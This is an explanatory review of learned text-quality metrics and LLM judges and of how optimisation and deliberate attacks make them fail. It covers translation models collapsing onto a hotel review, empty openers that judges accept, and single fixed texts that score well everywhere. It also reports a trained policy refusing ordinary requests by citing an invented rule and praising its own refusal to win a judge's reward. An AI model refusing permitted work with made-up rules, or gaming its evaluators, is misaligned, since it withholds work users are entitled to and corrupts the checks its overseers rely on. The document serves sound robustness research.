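# Adversarial attacks on learned text-quality metrics, and what carried over to LLM judges

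## How learned metrics and LLM judges score text

An automatic evaluation metric is a program that gives a machine-written text a numerical score estimating its quality. Developers of translation, summarisation and dialogue systems rely on these metrics because human rating is slow and expensive, and teams that change their systems daily need daily scores. Researchers call the text being scored the hypothesis. In translation, a hypothesis comes with a source (the original text) and usually a reference (a human translation of it).

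The oldest metrics still in use count the words shared by the text being scored (the hypothesis) and a reference text. Researchers later built learned metrics, which are neural models usually fine-tuned on human ratings. More recently, they have prompted large language models (LLMs) to rate text, and a model used this way is called an LLM judge. In most early comparisons, learned metrics agreed with human raters better than word counts did, but they could also be badly wrong. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that the learned metric BLEURT gave a repetitive German hotel review a score of 0.87, on a scale of roughly 0 to 1, when the reference was the string "123".

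### Word overlap

BLEU, for years the standard metric in translation, works on n-grams, runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4 it computes a precision $p_n$, the share of the hypothesis's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Each n-gram in the reference can match only once, and the counts run over the whole test set. The score is

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

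where $BP$ is a brevity penalty that falls below 1 when the output is shorter than the reference. Without it, a system could do well by printing only the few words it was most likely to get right. chrF compares runs of characters instead of words. ROUGE, common in summarisation, measures recall: how many of the reference's n-grams turn up in the hypothesis, or, in the variant ROUGE-L, how long a sequence of words the two texts share in the same order.

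Surface matching has well-known flaws. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) points out that, for the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars". BLEU also drops only slightly when a sentence swaps a long cause and a long effect, since nearly all the short n-grams stay the same. But word overlap gives almost no credit to text unrelated to the reference, an advantage that matters for everything below. When Zhang and colleagues paired up a million random sentences, BLEU on those pairs was around zero.

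### Embeddings, probabilities and regression

BERTScore replaces exact matches with similarity between embeddings, the vectors that a language model such as BERT computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its context. Write $\mathbf{y}_i$ for the token vectors of the reference and $\mathbf{h}_j$ for those of the hypothesis, all scaled to length one. Each token takes as its partner the most similar token on the other side:

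$$R = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_i \max_j \mathbf{y}_i^\top \mathbf{h}_j, \qquad P = \frac{1}{|h|}\sum_j \max_i \mathbf{y}_i^\top \mathbf{h}_j, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The calculation uses no human ratings. Because the raw scores fall in a narrow range, Zhang and colleagues used the average score $b$ of their random pairs as a baseline and rescaled $R$ to $(R-b)/(1-b)$. This makes the scores easier to read without changing any ranking.

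BARTScore starts from a different idea. Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), in *BARTScore*, treat evaluation as a generation problem: if a hypothesis is good, a pre-trained model should find it easy to produce from the source or the reference. The model is BART, which takes in one text and generates another token by token. For an input text $a$ and an output text $b$ of $m$ tokens, the score is the mean log-probability per token, a form that *Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis* (2022) spells out:

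$$\text{BARTScore}(a \to b) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p(b_t \mid b_{<t}, a)$$

BARTScore measures faithfulness when run from source to hypothesis, precision when run from reference to hypothesis, and recall when run from hypothesis to reference. The average of precision and recall serves as an F score. The formula measures how predictable a text is, and a predictable text can still be wrong. Scores also depend on phrasing in ways that have little to do with quality. Yuan and colleagues found that adding the words "such as" to the translated text improved the metric's correlation with human ratings on German–English by three percentage points. Although they added the words to improve the metric, the result shows that two fixed words can shift its scores.

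BLEURT and COMET learn directly from human ratings. *BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) feeds the reference and hypothesis to BERT as one joined input. BERT returns a vector for each token and a vector $\mathbf{v}$ for the whole pair. A linear layer turns $\mathbf{v}$ into a predicted rating, $\hat{y} = W\mathbf{v} + b$, and training minimises the squared difference between $\hat{y}$ and the human rating.

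Rated pairs typically number only a few thousand, so Sellam and colleagues first trained BLEURT on synthetic ones. They took 1.8 million segments of Wikipedia and altered them by filling in masked words, translating them into another language and back, and deleting words, which produced about 6.5 million variants. BLEURT learned to predict nine signals for each pair, including BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore. They included the deletions to prepare it for "pathological" behaviour such as empty or truncated output. But every synthetic pair consisted of a sentence and a variant of it, so this training did not cover fluent text on an unrelated subject.

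COMET, from Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, adds the source and keeps the texts apart for longer. A multilingual encoder, XLM-RoBERTa, processes source, hypothesis and reference separately, and the metric averages the token vectors of each into one sentence vector. In the notation of Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2025), in *Hacking Neural Evaluation Metrics with Single Hub Text*, with $x$ the source, $h$ the hypothesis, $y$ the reference and $f$ the encoder,

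$$S(h; x, y) = s(\mathbf{v}_x, \mathbf{v}_h, \mathbf{v}_y), \qquad \mathbf{v}_x = f(x),\ \mathbf{v}_h = f(h),\ \mathbf{v}_y = f(y)$$

The output layer $s$ is a small feed-forward network. In the original design its input consists of $\mathbf{v}_h$ and $\mathbf{v}_y$ themselves, together with the element-wise products and absolute differences of $\mathbf{v}_h$ with each of the other two. Rei and colleagues left the raw source vector out because including it improved correlation by a negligible 0.0009. Training again minimises squared error against human scores. (A second version of COMET learns from rankings, by pulling the better of two translations closer to source and reference than the worse one.)

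In BLEURT, each word of the hypothesis can interact with each word of the reference inside the network, whereas COMET's output layer receives information about the hypothesis only through the single vector $\mathbf{v}_h$. If $s$ assigns a high score to a string's vector when it is paired with most sources and references, that string will score well on most of a test set, whatever its content.

Metrics that score text without a reference are called reference-free, and translation researchers call this approach quality estimation. COMETKiwi, the best-known example, resembles BLEURT but takes the source text as input instead of a reference.

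### LLM judges

An LLM judge generates its score as part of a text reply, rather than through an output layer of this kind. The user's prompt contains the source, the hypothesis, sometimes a reference, and an instruction to rate. In pointwise scoring, the judge rates one hypothesis by itself. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest form, in which twelve public models receive the same template with no examples or fine-tuning.

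More elaborate judges work from a rubric. In TransRubric, which the Tencent Hunyuan Team released with its translation models (*Hy-MT3*, 2026), the judge lists each problem in a translation, with its type and severity, before giving a score from 0 to 100. For its main results, the team averages the scores of two judge models. Over ten runs on the same translation, the scores had a standard deviation of 3.3 points, compared with 15.6 points across ten human annotators. This comparison somewhat favors the judge, because it sets repeated scores from one rater against scores from ten different people, and consistent scores can still be wrong.

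In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two candidate texts and picks the better one. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) use this method to select translations in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*. An LLM produces a pool of candidate translations, LLM judges compare them in a round robin, and the team submits the winner. In their tests on the previous year's data, this worked clearly better than scoring each candidate separately and keeping the best.

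An LLM judge receives its instructions and the hypothesis as one stream of text, so the hypothesis can contain text that works as an instruction. This does not happen with COMET, because its regression layer does not take instructions.

### How researchers validate a metric

Researchers test whether a metric works by checking how well its scores agree with human ratings. In translation, most of this evidence comes from WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, which runs competitions for translation systems and for the metrics that score them. Human annotators rate the systems' output. Under one protocol, Error Span Annotation, they mark the errors and then set a slider between 0 ("broken") and 100 ("perfect"). Under another, Multidimensional Quality Metrics, the score is calculated from the errors, generally by subtracting one point for a minor error and five for a major one.

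The organisers then compare the metric's scores with these ratings. Rei and colleagues used a version of Kendall's tau,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

where $C$ counts the pairs of translations that the metric orders as the annotators did and $D$ counts the rest. On English–Czech, their ranking version of COMET reached 0.603 and BLEU 0.364. Recent WMT editions measure agreement at two levels. At the system level, soft pairwise accuracy asks whether metric and annotators reach the same conclusion about which of two translation systems is better, and with similar statistical confidence. Segment-level measures ask the same sort of question about individual passages.

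All of these are averages over the output of ordinary systems, about twenty of them per language pair at WMT25. A metric can agree with people on everything such systems produce and still score other text arbitrarily. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about training: the rated data consist mostly of valid translations, so COMET was probably never trained on an empty translation that a person rated zero. Sellam and colleagues worried about "quality drift", by which they meant systems getting better, but text built to score well departs from the data in a different way.

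The WMT25 organisers included a control metric, Sentinel-cand, which receives only the hypothesis, without the source or a reference, so it cannot check whether a translation is correct. Yet its system-level agreement with annotators was 0.572, above COMETKiwi's 0.526, and its segment-level agreement was 0.494, slightly above the 0.489 of GPT-4.1 used as a judge. Presumably better systems also write more fluently, so fluency predicts quality well enough among normal entries. It stops predicting quality when someone submits fluent text that doesn't translate the source.

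### Metrics and judges in use in 2025 and 2026

WMT merged its separate competitions for metrics and quality estimation in 2025, and WMT (2026) kept the merged format. The table shows how well some of the metrics above and a leading LLM judge in each year agreed with human ratings. The 2026 figures come from the official findings, as reproduced in *Hy-MT3*. The two years used different segment-level measures and language pairs, so scores can be compared only within a column.

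| | 2025, system | 2025, segment | 2026, system | 2026, segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge (GPT-4.1 in 2025, Gemini 3.6 Flash in 2026) | 0.849 | 0.489 | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| BERTScore | 0.770 | 0.553 | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | 0.526 | 0.484 | 0.724 | 0.426 |

In 2025, LLM judges were best at ranking systems but poor at ranking individual passages, where chrF, BERTScore and the similar embedding metric YiSi-1 did best. Lavie and colleagues call this surprising and do not fully explain it, though they mention harder and longer source texts and a wider range of languages. By 2026, the strongest judges led at both levels. Averaged across the two levels, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.830 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.828.

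In the Tencent team's table, a judge built on the older Llama 3.3 70B averaged 0.697, below chrF at 0.746. This is an exception to the team's conclusion that all LLM-based evaluators clearly beat conventional metrics. The rubric in TransRubric adds very little on this test, where TransRubric scored 0.832 and the official entry that uses the same Gemini model scored 0.830.

Learned metrics and LLM judges have become less distinct. MetricX-25 is a regression metric trained on human ratings, as COMET is, but it starts from Gemma 3, an LLM with 12 billion parameters. Another 2025 entry scored text by its average token likelihood under Gemma 3, which is essentially BARTScore with a larger model. It finished near the bottom at the system level. COMET-22 remains a standard baseline.

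### Three failures, three settings

Papers on the weaknesses of metrics often use "robustness" for several different things. One is over-scoring, where a bad text gets a higher score than it deserves. When Zouhar and colleagues replaced Russian translations with Ukrainian ones, COMET-22, given Russian references, still scored them at 0.797, against 0.853 for the Russian. Another is insensitivity, where introducing a serious error into a text barely changes its score, as happened with BLEU when cause and effect were swapped. A third is over-penalising, where the score drops sharply after a change that doesn't affect quality, as BLEU's did for "consumers prefer imported cars".

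Over-penalising and over-scoring call for different evidence. An experiment that lowers a metric's score by substituting synonyms demonstrates over-penalising, but it doesn't test whether gibberish can win a competition. A remedy for one problem can worsen the other, since a metric that reacts strongly to every edit will catch more errors but also penalise more harmless paraphrases. In pairwise comparison there is no score to inflate, so over-scoring means that the worse text wins.

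How the bad text was produced matters just as much. In a diagnostic test, a researcher writes or assembles inputs with known faults, as Zouhar and colleagues did. WMT invites such "challenge sets" every year, and in 2025 they showed that automatic evaluators still overrated fluent but irrelevant content. These tests measure error rates only for the faults that researchers thought to include.

An attacker searches for whatever text scores highest. Deguchi and colleagues attacked COMET this way, looking for a single string that would score well on every sentence of a test set. A successful attack shows how badly the metric can fail, but not how often such failures would occur in practice. The search may also need access to the metric's internals.

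An optimiser can find text that an evaluator overrates without anyone intending to attack the evaluator. A training procedure, or a selection step like the round robin of Wu and colleagues, keeps whatever the evaluator rates highly, so it is more likely to find such text the longer it runs or the more candidates it tries. Yan and colleagues found the hotel review this way while fine-tuning a translation model to raise its BLEURT score.

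## Training a system against its evaluator until the output collapses

Yan and colleagues fine-tuned a translation model using BLEURT as the training signal, and by the end it produced the same hotel review for hundreds of unrelated English sentences. Researchers can test any evaluator this way, by training a system on the evaluator's score for long enough and then reading its output. Others have done this with dialogue metrics and LLM judges, in one case by accident.

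### Minimum risk training

Translation models normally learn by maximum likelihood. For each source sentence in the training data, training raises the probability of the human translation, token by token, and no metric plays any part. Minimum risk training (MRT), which Shen and colleagues proposed for translation in 2015, adds a second stage in which the model produces its own translations and a metric scores them. Let $x$ be a source sentence, $y$ its reference, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $\Delta(\hat{y}, y)$ the loss of a candidate translation $\hat{y}$, for instance one minus its metric score. MRT minimises the expected loss, or risk, over the training data $\mathcal{D}$:

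$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}}\ \sum_{\hat{y}\in\mathcal{Y}(x)} P(\hat{y}\mid x;\theta)\,\Delta(\hat{y},y)$$

$\mathcal{Y}(x)$ is the set of all possible translations of $x$, which is far too large to list, so each training step uses a few candidates generated by the current model. (Yan and colleagues took 12 per sentence, using beam search, which extends the most probable partial translations word by word.) The metric scores each candidate against the reference. The average loss weights each candidate by the model's probability for it, rescaled so that the weights sum to one, and gradient descent changes $\theta$ to lower this average. The method uses only the metric's scores, so it works even with a metric like BLEU that has no usable gradient.

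Write $q_i$ for the rescaled probability of candidate $i$, $m_i$ for its metric score and $\bar{m}$ for the weighted average score. If the loss is $1-m$, each update pushes the log-probability of candidate $i$ in proportion to $q_i(m_i-\bar{m})$. Here is an invented example with three candidates, whose average score is 0.69:

| Candidate | Probability $q$ | Metric score $m$ | Push $q(m-0.69)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
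| A: accurate translation | 0.60 | 0.70 | +0.006 |
| B: clumsy translation | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.027 |
| C: fluent sentence on another subject, overrated by the metric | 0.10 | 0.90 | +0.021 |

An update that adds ten times the push to each log-probability raises A from 0.60 to about 0.64 and C from 0.10 to about 0.125. C grows fastest in relative terms. If the updates continue, C ends up with nearly all of the probability, the average score approaches 0.90, and the model no longer translates.

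The push depends on $q$ as much as on the score. If C had started with a probability of one in a thousand, its push would have been about 90 times smaller, and if it had never appeared among the candidates, it would have received none. MRT therefore finds overrated texts only if the model already produces them occasionally or can reach them in small steps from texts it does produce.

### Six metrics and six language directions

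Yan and colleagues trained standard translation models between English and each of German, Chinese and Finnish, in both directions. After maximum-likelihood training, they fine-tuned each model separately on BLEU, BERTScore, BARTScore, BLEURT, COMET and UniTE. They used two forms of UniTE, a regression metric with the same multilingual encoder as COMET, one with the reference only and one with the source as well. From each run they kept the checkpoint that scored highest on the metric being optimized, and measured how much its scores on the other metrics had changed.

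| Direction | BLEURT, trained on BLEURT | BLEU, trained on BLEURT | BLEU, trained on BARTScore | BLEU, trained on COMET | BLEU, trained on UniTE (reference only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | +15.0% | −100% | −100% | −14.8% | −31.7% |
| German–English | +0.4% | −1.3% | −99.7% | −5.1% | −16.6% |
| English–Chinese | +29.0% | −96.8% | −100% | −5.9% | −10.5% |
| Chinese–English | +1.7% | −7.1% | −98.0% | −7.1% | −12.1% |
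| English–Finnish | +2.2% | −51.2% | −100% | −12.2% | −14.6% |
| Finnish–English | +0.3% | −3.7% | −7.9% | −2.6% | −10.5% |

On English–German, BLEU fell from 28.4 to zero while BLEURT rose. COMET dropped by 435%, from positive to well below zero. The model gave the hotel review as its translation of 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, and a version differing by one capital letter for another 386, so the two made up more than a third of the output. The review scored between 0.83 and 0.90 against three references that had nothing to do with hotels. Yan and colleagues also computed the entropy of the outputs, a measure of their variety. It fell from 11.55 bits, the value for 3,003 different sentences, to 6.58, the value for an even choice among about 96.

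Training on BARTScore did more damage and produced less fluent output. On German–English, the most frequent outputs were "Mallorca!" repeated over and over. When Yan and colleagues optimised only the recall form of BARTScore, which is the probability of the reference given the hypothesis, they instead got a universal suffix, a string that can follow a correct translation without lowering its score. The recall form allows this because it uses the hypothesis only as input. BART assigns no probability to the hypothesis's words, so extra text lowers the score only if it makes the reference harder to predict.

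Training on COMET or UniTE did not make the translations collapse in any language direction. It did lower BLEU on English–German by 15% to 39%, which Yan and colleagues attribute to translations that keep the meaning of the reference but use other words. That may be right, since COMET and both forms of UniTE mostly rose together. But training on UniTE with the source lowered COMET by 4% on English–German while raising UniTE itself by 22%, and no human raters checked the translations. The method also detects a flaw only when another metric disagrees, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge. COMET and UniTE share an encoder, so they could easily share a weakness.

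### Why the hotel review won

Yan and colleagues explain the failures of BLEURT and BARTScore differently. They attribute BLEURT's failure to training data. The English–German training corpus contains many hotel reviews that closely resemble one another, which makes such sentences easy for the translation model to produce. Yan and colleagues suggest that BLEURT overrates these sentences because its own training data derive from the same translation corpora. They attribute BARTScore's failure to its averaging of token probabilities, which favours text that is easy to generate.

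The evidence for the BARTScore explanation is good. If the first word of an output has a log-probability of −8 and each of 19 repetitions has −0.05, the mean is about −0.45. That is higher than the −0.69 for a sentence in which every token has a probability of one half, so repetition can raise the score whatever the word. Training against BARTScore also made the output collapse in five of six translation directions, even though Yan and colleagues used one BART model and an F score for translation into English, and a different BART model and the faithfulness form for the rest. The exception was Finnish–English, where BARTScore rose by just 1.2%, so the system probably never learned to exploit the flaw.

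The data explanation is only partly convincing. It accounts well for which text the models produced, since a model is likely to repeat sentences that were frequent in its training data. But the German–English models learned from the same sentence pairs, including the English halves of the same hotel reviews, and training them on BLEURT changed almost nothing. Their BLEURT score peaked after 100 steps, compared with 5,750 for English–German. Frequent sentences in the corpus are therefore not enough to cause a collapse. Training on BLEURT also collapsed the output for English–Chinese, where the training corpus was different and Yan and colleagues document no hotel reviews. They did not examine the metric's own training data. The synthetic pairs for the original BLEURT came from Wikipedia, but the experiment used a later version, BLEURT-20.

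BLEURT's design doesn't explain the failure either, because the reference-only form of UniTE is also a regression metric with the same two inputs, and it did not fail. In the table, the results vary with the target language. BLEURT failed badly on German and Chinese, partly on Finnish, and never on English. Lower reliability outside English would produce this pattern, but none of the experiments isolates that cause. Adding a second metric or the ordinary likelihood loss to the training signal prevented the collapse on English–German.

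### Chatbots that learn one reply

A year earlier, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022), in *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, had run a similar experiment on chatbots. Their reference-free metrics scored a reply against the conversation so far. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model (called the policy) produces an output, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards outputs that earned more than expected. MRT works similarly, but with an explicit list of candidates. The policy was the chatbot Blenderbot, and each run used one of six metrics as the reward and one of three collections of conversations. Deriu and colleagues ran each of the 18 combinations ten times and kept the run with the highest reward.

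In 13 of the 18 combinations, the policy settled on one fixed reply, whatever the other speaker had written. In three it repeated the conversation with small changes, and in two it filled a fixed template with words from the conversation. These strategies outscored human replies in 15 combinations. The most extreme case involved ATT, a metric trained to distinguish human replies from machine-written ones. On the PersonaChat collection, human replies averaged 0.0024, while a jumble of swear words and punctuation averaged 0.813.

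ATT was a poor metric, with a correlation of −0.10 with human ratings on PersonaChat, so it is not very surprising that it could be fooled. The result for USR-Retrieval, which scores how well a reply fits its context, is more informative because its correlation with human ratings, 0.52 to 0.61, was among the highest in the study. Even so, parroting or a fixed reply scored at least 0.977 out of 1 on it in every collection, while human replies scored 0.89 to 0.93.

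Some of the collapses were less complete than the summary suggests. In five of the 13 fixed-reply cases, the policy gave its most frequent reply in fewer than 70% of conversations, and in one of those five the figure was only 1%. Nobody rated the replies, and a friendly question about hobbies is a passable answer to a few messages, though a bad one to most.

Deriu and colleagues also tried copying the conversation into the reply, without any training. On the DailyDialog collection, this scored 9.43 under USR-Full, the combined version of the metric, compared with 7.90 for human replies and 7.09 for the template that reinforcement learning had found. Reinforcement learning had missed a simple trick that scored much higher. The COMET and UniTE results in the translation experiment therefore call for caution, since a metric can withstand training just because the training didn't search well.

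### Empty answers that LLM judges accept

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same failure in a training run that went wrong. The researchers were using reinforcement learning to teach a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The judge received the question, a reference answer and the model's response, and replied yes or no. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, 94% of the responses were the same short heading, the kind that introduces reasoning, with no reasoning after it, and nearly all the rest were variants. The judge marked about 90% of them correct.

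Zhao and colleagues then tested other judges with ten nearly empty responses: a blank space, punctuation marks, and openers in four languages. They submitted each one as an answer to every question in five test sets, which ranged from school arithmetic to general reasoning. The false-positive rate is the share of questions on which the judge accepted the response. The last column of the table gives each judge's agreement with human graders on ordinary answers, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

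| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Worst case | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 76.9% | 92.0% | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | not measured |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 0.70 |
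| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | not measured |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did but still accepted two thirds of the empty responses. As with USR-Retrieval, good agreement on ordinary answers gave no protection. Averages can also hide failures on individual responses. General-Verifier, a model built to check answers, rejected most of the ten responses but accepted one opener on 87% of competition mathematics problems. The judges were given the reference, as BLEURT was. However, BLEURT gave a high score to a fluent paragraph that resembled the kind of text it was built to score, while the judges accepted responses that contained no answer.

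Larger judges were not safer. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the false-positive rate was lowest at 0.5 billion parameters, but that model's verdicts barely agreed with GPT-4o's. The rate rose at 1.5 and 3 billion, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the largest models solve the question themselves and compare the reference with their own solution, ignoring the response. When they tested this by deleting the question from the prompt, the 72-billion model's false-positive rate dropped from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on harder school mathematics. It fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on the general reasoning set NaturalReasoning, so something else must be causing false positives there. LLaMA3-70B also fits the hypothesis badly. It accepted empty responses more often on competition mathematics (89.1%) than on school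 arithmetic (83.4%), although it should have found the competition problems harder to solve.

Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the average rate to 50.9% for the 72-billion-parameter model but raised it from 12.6% to 40.4% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Retraining a judge on examples of empty openers worked far better.

### Which flaws a model finds, and what newer judges accept

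Newer judges mostly reject these responses. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested 14 families of empty or manipulative answers on 471 mathematics problems, using two judges released in 2026. Qwen3.6-35B accepted essentially one of them, a lone bracket. Qwen3.8-27B accepted one opener on 1.5% of problems, a single word on 0.4%, and nothing else. A list of known tricks is still a weak test, because a model in training can find others.

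To predict which flaw a model would exploit first, Lyu and colleagues multiplied two rates measurable before training: how often the starting policy produces a pattern, $\hat{p}$, and how often the judge wrongly accepts it, its false-positive rate (FPR). They call the product, $\hat{p}\cdot\text{FPR}$, the pattern's exposure. The policy learned to exploit the judge in 12 of their 36 main runs, and each time the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. FPR alone predicted the first pattern in six of those 12 runs, and $\hat{p}$ alone in two.

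A refined version of the score replaces FPR with $\text{FPR}-q_0$, where $q_0$ is the judge's average acceptance rate at the start, and divides by the standard deviation of the verdicts. Apart from that division, it is the same expression as the push $q(m-\bar{m})$ in minimum risk training. It separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than plain exposure did. It also offers an explanation for the hotel reviews, which were common in the corpus in both directions between English and German. The translation models probably had a similar tendency to produce them in both directions, but BLEURT presumably scored them higher in one than in the other. Yan and colleagues did not measure either the tendency or the scores.

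The prediction has limits. The policy was small (1.5 billion parameters) and produced these patterns on its own only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so Lyu and colleagues planted them in its fine-tuning data. Examples with planted patterns made up about a quarter of that data in the main runs and 3% to 3.8% in six later ones. Three runs without planted patterns, against the most vulnerable judge, showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The experiments therefore show which flaw a policy comes to exploit when it can already produce several, but give little evidence of how often a policy would find one without planted examples. Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems. The training method rewards each answer relative to a group of eight, so a trick that the judge accepts earns a larger relative reward when most of the honest answers have failed.

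Policies sometimes collapse on their own, as the accident with Qwen2.5-72B showed. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe another case in which five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly onto empty outputs, within about 170 steps. They argue that an evaluator's error rate matters less than whether the model can learn to trigger the errors. In one study they cite, reversing the reward on a random 40% of questions, which a model can't learn to trigger, only lowered final accuracy from 75.9% to 72.0%. In another, the checker wrongly accepted any response that contained a particular word, which a model can learn to write, and accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a sound checker.

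The exploit can also be long and complex. *Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for LLM agents, reports that an agent in training learned to put increasingly complex code into its tool calls, which overwhelmed the LLM judge and led it to accept wrong results. Adding a style check stopped this.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more elaborate exploit. The researchers treated the strong model gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard, used its scores to train smaller judges, and trained policies against those judges. When the small judge scored without reasoning first, the policies eventually earned nearly full marks from it while their gold-standard scores fell. Larger judges only delayed this, and a rubric written by the gold-standard model didn't prevent it. When the small judge had learned to reason before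 scoring, the policies' gold-standard scores kept rising, most steeply after 700 to 1,000 steps.

When Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that the apparent success came from a trick. A policy built on Llama-3.1-8B was refusing ordinary requests, such as one for a short essay on good habits. It cited an invented rule that forbade exactly that request, then added an assessment praising the refusal. It did so consistently across the 100 outputs they inspected. They rewrote the gold-standard judge's prompt several times to rule out the trick, but the judge still rewarded it.

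The trick also worked on a judge that had played no part in the training. On the creative-writing half of the Arena-Hard benchmark, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a baseline model, the policy won about 90% of the time and ranked above Gemini 2.5. It won only 39% on the benchmark's hard prompts, but a policy trained against a pairwise judge reached 86% there. Policies built on two Qwen models did not do as well, so the result may depend on the starting model. Still, it weakens a safeguard that had worked for translation, which was to check the output with a second metric. On English–German, every other metric fell when BLEURT was fooled, so anyone who computed a second score would have noticed. GPT-4.1 ranked the refusals near the top, even though its format and prompts differed from those used in training. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, however, so a judge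 from another company might have caught the trick.

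## A single fixed text that scores well on every test item

The hotel review that BLEURT overrated turned up by accident at the end of a training run. In a fixed-text attack, an attacker searches for such a text deliberately and submits it for every item in a test set. Researchers have tried this on metrics for captioning, summarisation, translation and grammar correction, and on LLM judges. The results are easy to interpret because an output that ignores its input is almost always worthless, so nobody has to rate it by hand.

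### What constant or worthless output earns

Even metrics based on word overlap give some credit to a fixed text. In *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics*, Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia (2020) searched several datasets for the training sentence that would earn the highest BLEU when used as the answer to every test item. For MSVD, a collection of captioned short videos, the best sentence was "A man is playing", which scored 30.6, compared with 47.9 for the strongest captioning system of the time. On a set of photographs with Japanese captions, a sentence about a person skiing scored 16.3, which beat the 12.7 of a system that wrote English captions and translated them. A chatbot that answered every message with "Where do you want to go?" would have scored 3.8, not far below a trained baseline at 4.5.

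A fixed caption can score well on BLEU even though random pairs of sentences score around zero, because captions resemble one another far more than random sentences do, and these test sets have several references per item (up to 41 for MSVD), which gives a common phrase many chances to match. Caglayan and colleagues attribute the high scores to frequent n-grams, and they have good evidence. When they replaced every "a" in a set of human captions with a placeholder, BLEU fell from 19.95 to 9.20. Replacing the same share of words, chosen at random from the content words, lowered it only to 13.63. "A man is playing" scored only 0.15 on CIDEr, a captioning metric that gives common phrases little weight, against 0.78 for the strongest system. The search used the test references to choose the sentence, so its BLEU scores are best cases for an attacker.

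COMET gives credit for worthless text even when no one has searched for text that scores well. Zouhar and colleagues used COMET-22 to score the output of one real system from WMT 2023, then replaced that output with three kinds of worthless text.

| Output | English–German | English–Chinese | German–English | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real system | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.855 | 0.803 |
| Empty lines | 0.335 | 0.392 | 0.353 | 0.374 |
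| Fluent sentences on other subjects | 0.373 | 0.434 | 0.334 | 0.350 |
| The same sentences with their words shuffled | 0.244 | 0.419 | 0.264 | 0.347 |

A floor of about 0.35 does little harm by itself, because a ranking stays the same as long as real translations score above it, and they nearly always do. Across eight translation directions, an empty line outscored the real translation of the same sentence in only 21 of 12,861 cases. COMETKiwi did about as well overall, with 25 cases, but eight of those came from just 550 German–English sentences. More oddly, an empty line's score depends on the source sentence, even though an empty line is equally useless as a translation of any sentence.

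Output in the wrong language scores much higher. Replacing Russian with Ukrainian lowered the COMET-22 score by less than six points out of 100. Replacing it with Chinese gave a score of 0.536, still above the 0.463 for fluent Russian sentences on other subjects. COMET's multilingual encoder presumably gives sentences with the same meaning similar vectors whatever their language. This helps in comparing a source with its translation, but it means the score depends only partly on whether the customer can read the result.

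### A full stop as a summary

BERTScore has a much higher floor. Mu and Lim (2022), in *Universal Evasion Attacks on Summarization Scoring*, report that a single full stop averages about 0.892 against natural sentences on BERTScore's default settings. SimCLS, the best summarisation system in their comparison, averaged 0.8885 on CNN and Daily Mail news articles. The weakest averaged 0.8644, so several years of progress in summarisation raised the average by less than 0.03.

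The comparison is inexact, because Mu and Lim don't say that the 0.892 comes from the same news summaries. They give both scores for one article, about the cricketer Kevin Pietersen, where the full stop scored 0.8847, above the SimCLS summary's 0.8556 but slightly below SimCLS's average over the whole test set. Either way, a metric that scores a full stop about as high as the best summarisers is not measuring what its users think it is.

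Most of the score comes from the embeddings. In the default English model, RoBERTa-large, token vectors point in similar directions, so even unrelated tokens have a high cosine similarity, and BERTScore then takes the best match for each token. BERTScore's developers acknowledge in a release note, reproduced on the package-tracking site PyUp, that good and bad texts get very similar scores with RoBERTa models. They responded by rescaling scores against the average for random sentence pairs, which doesn't change any rankings.

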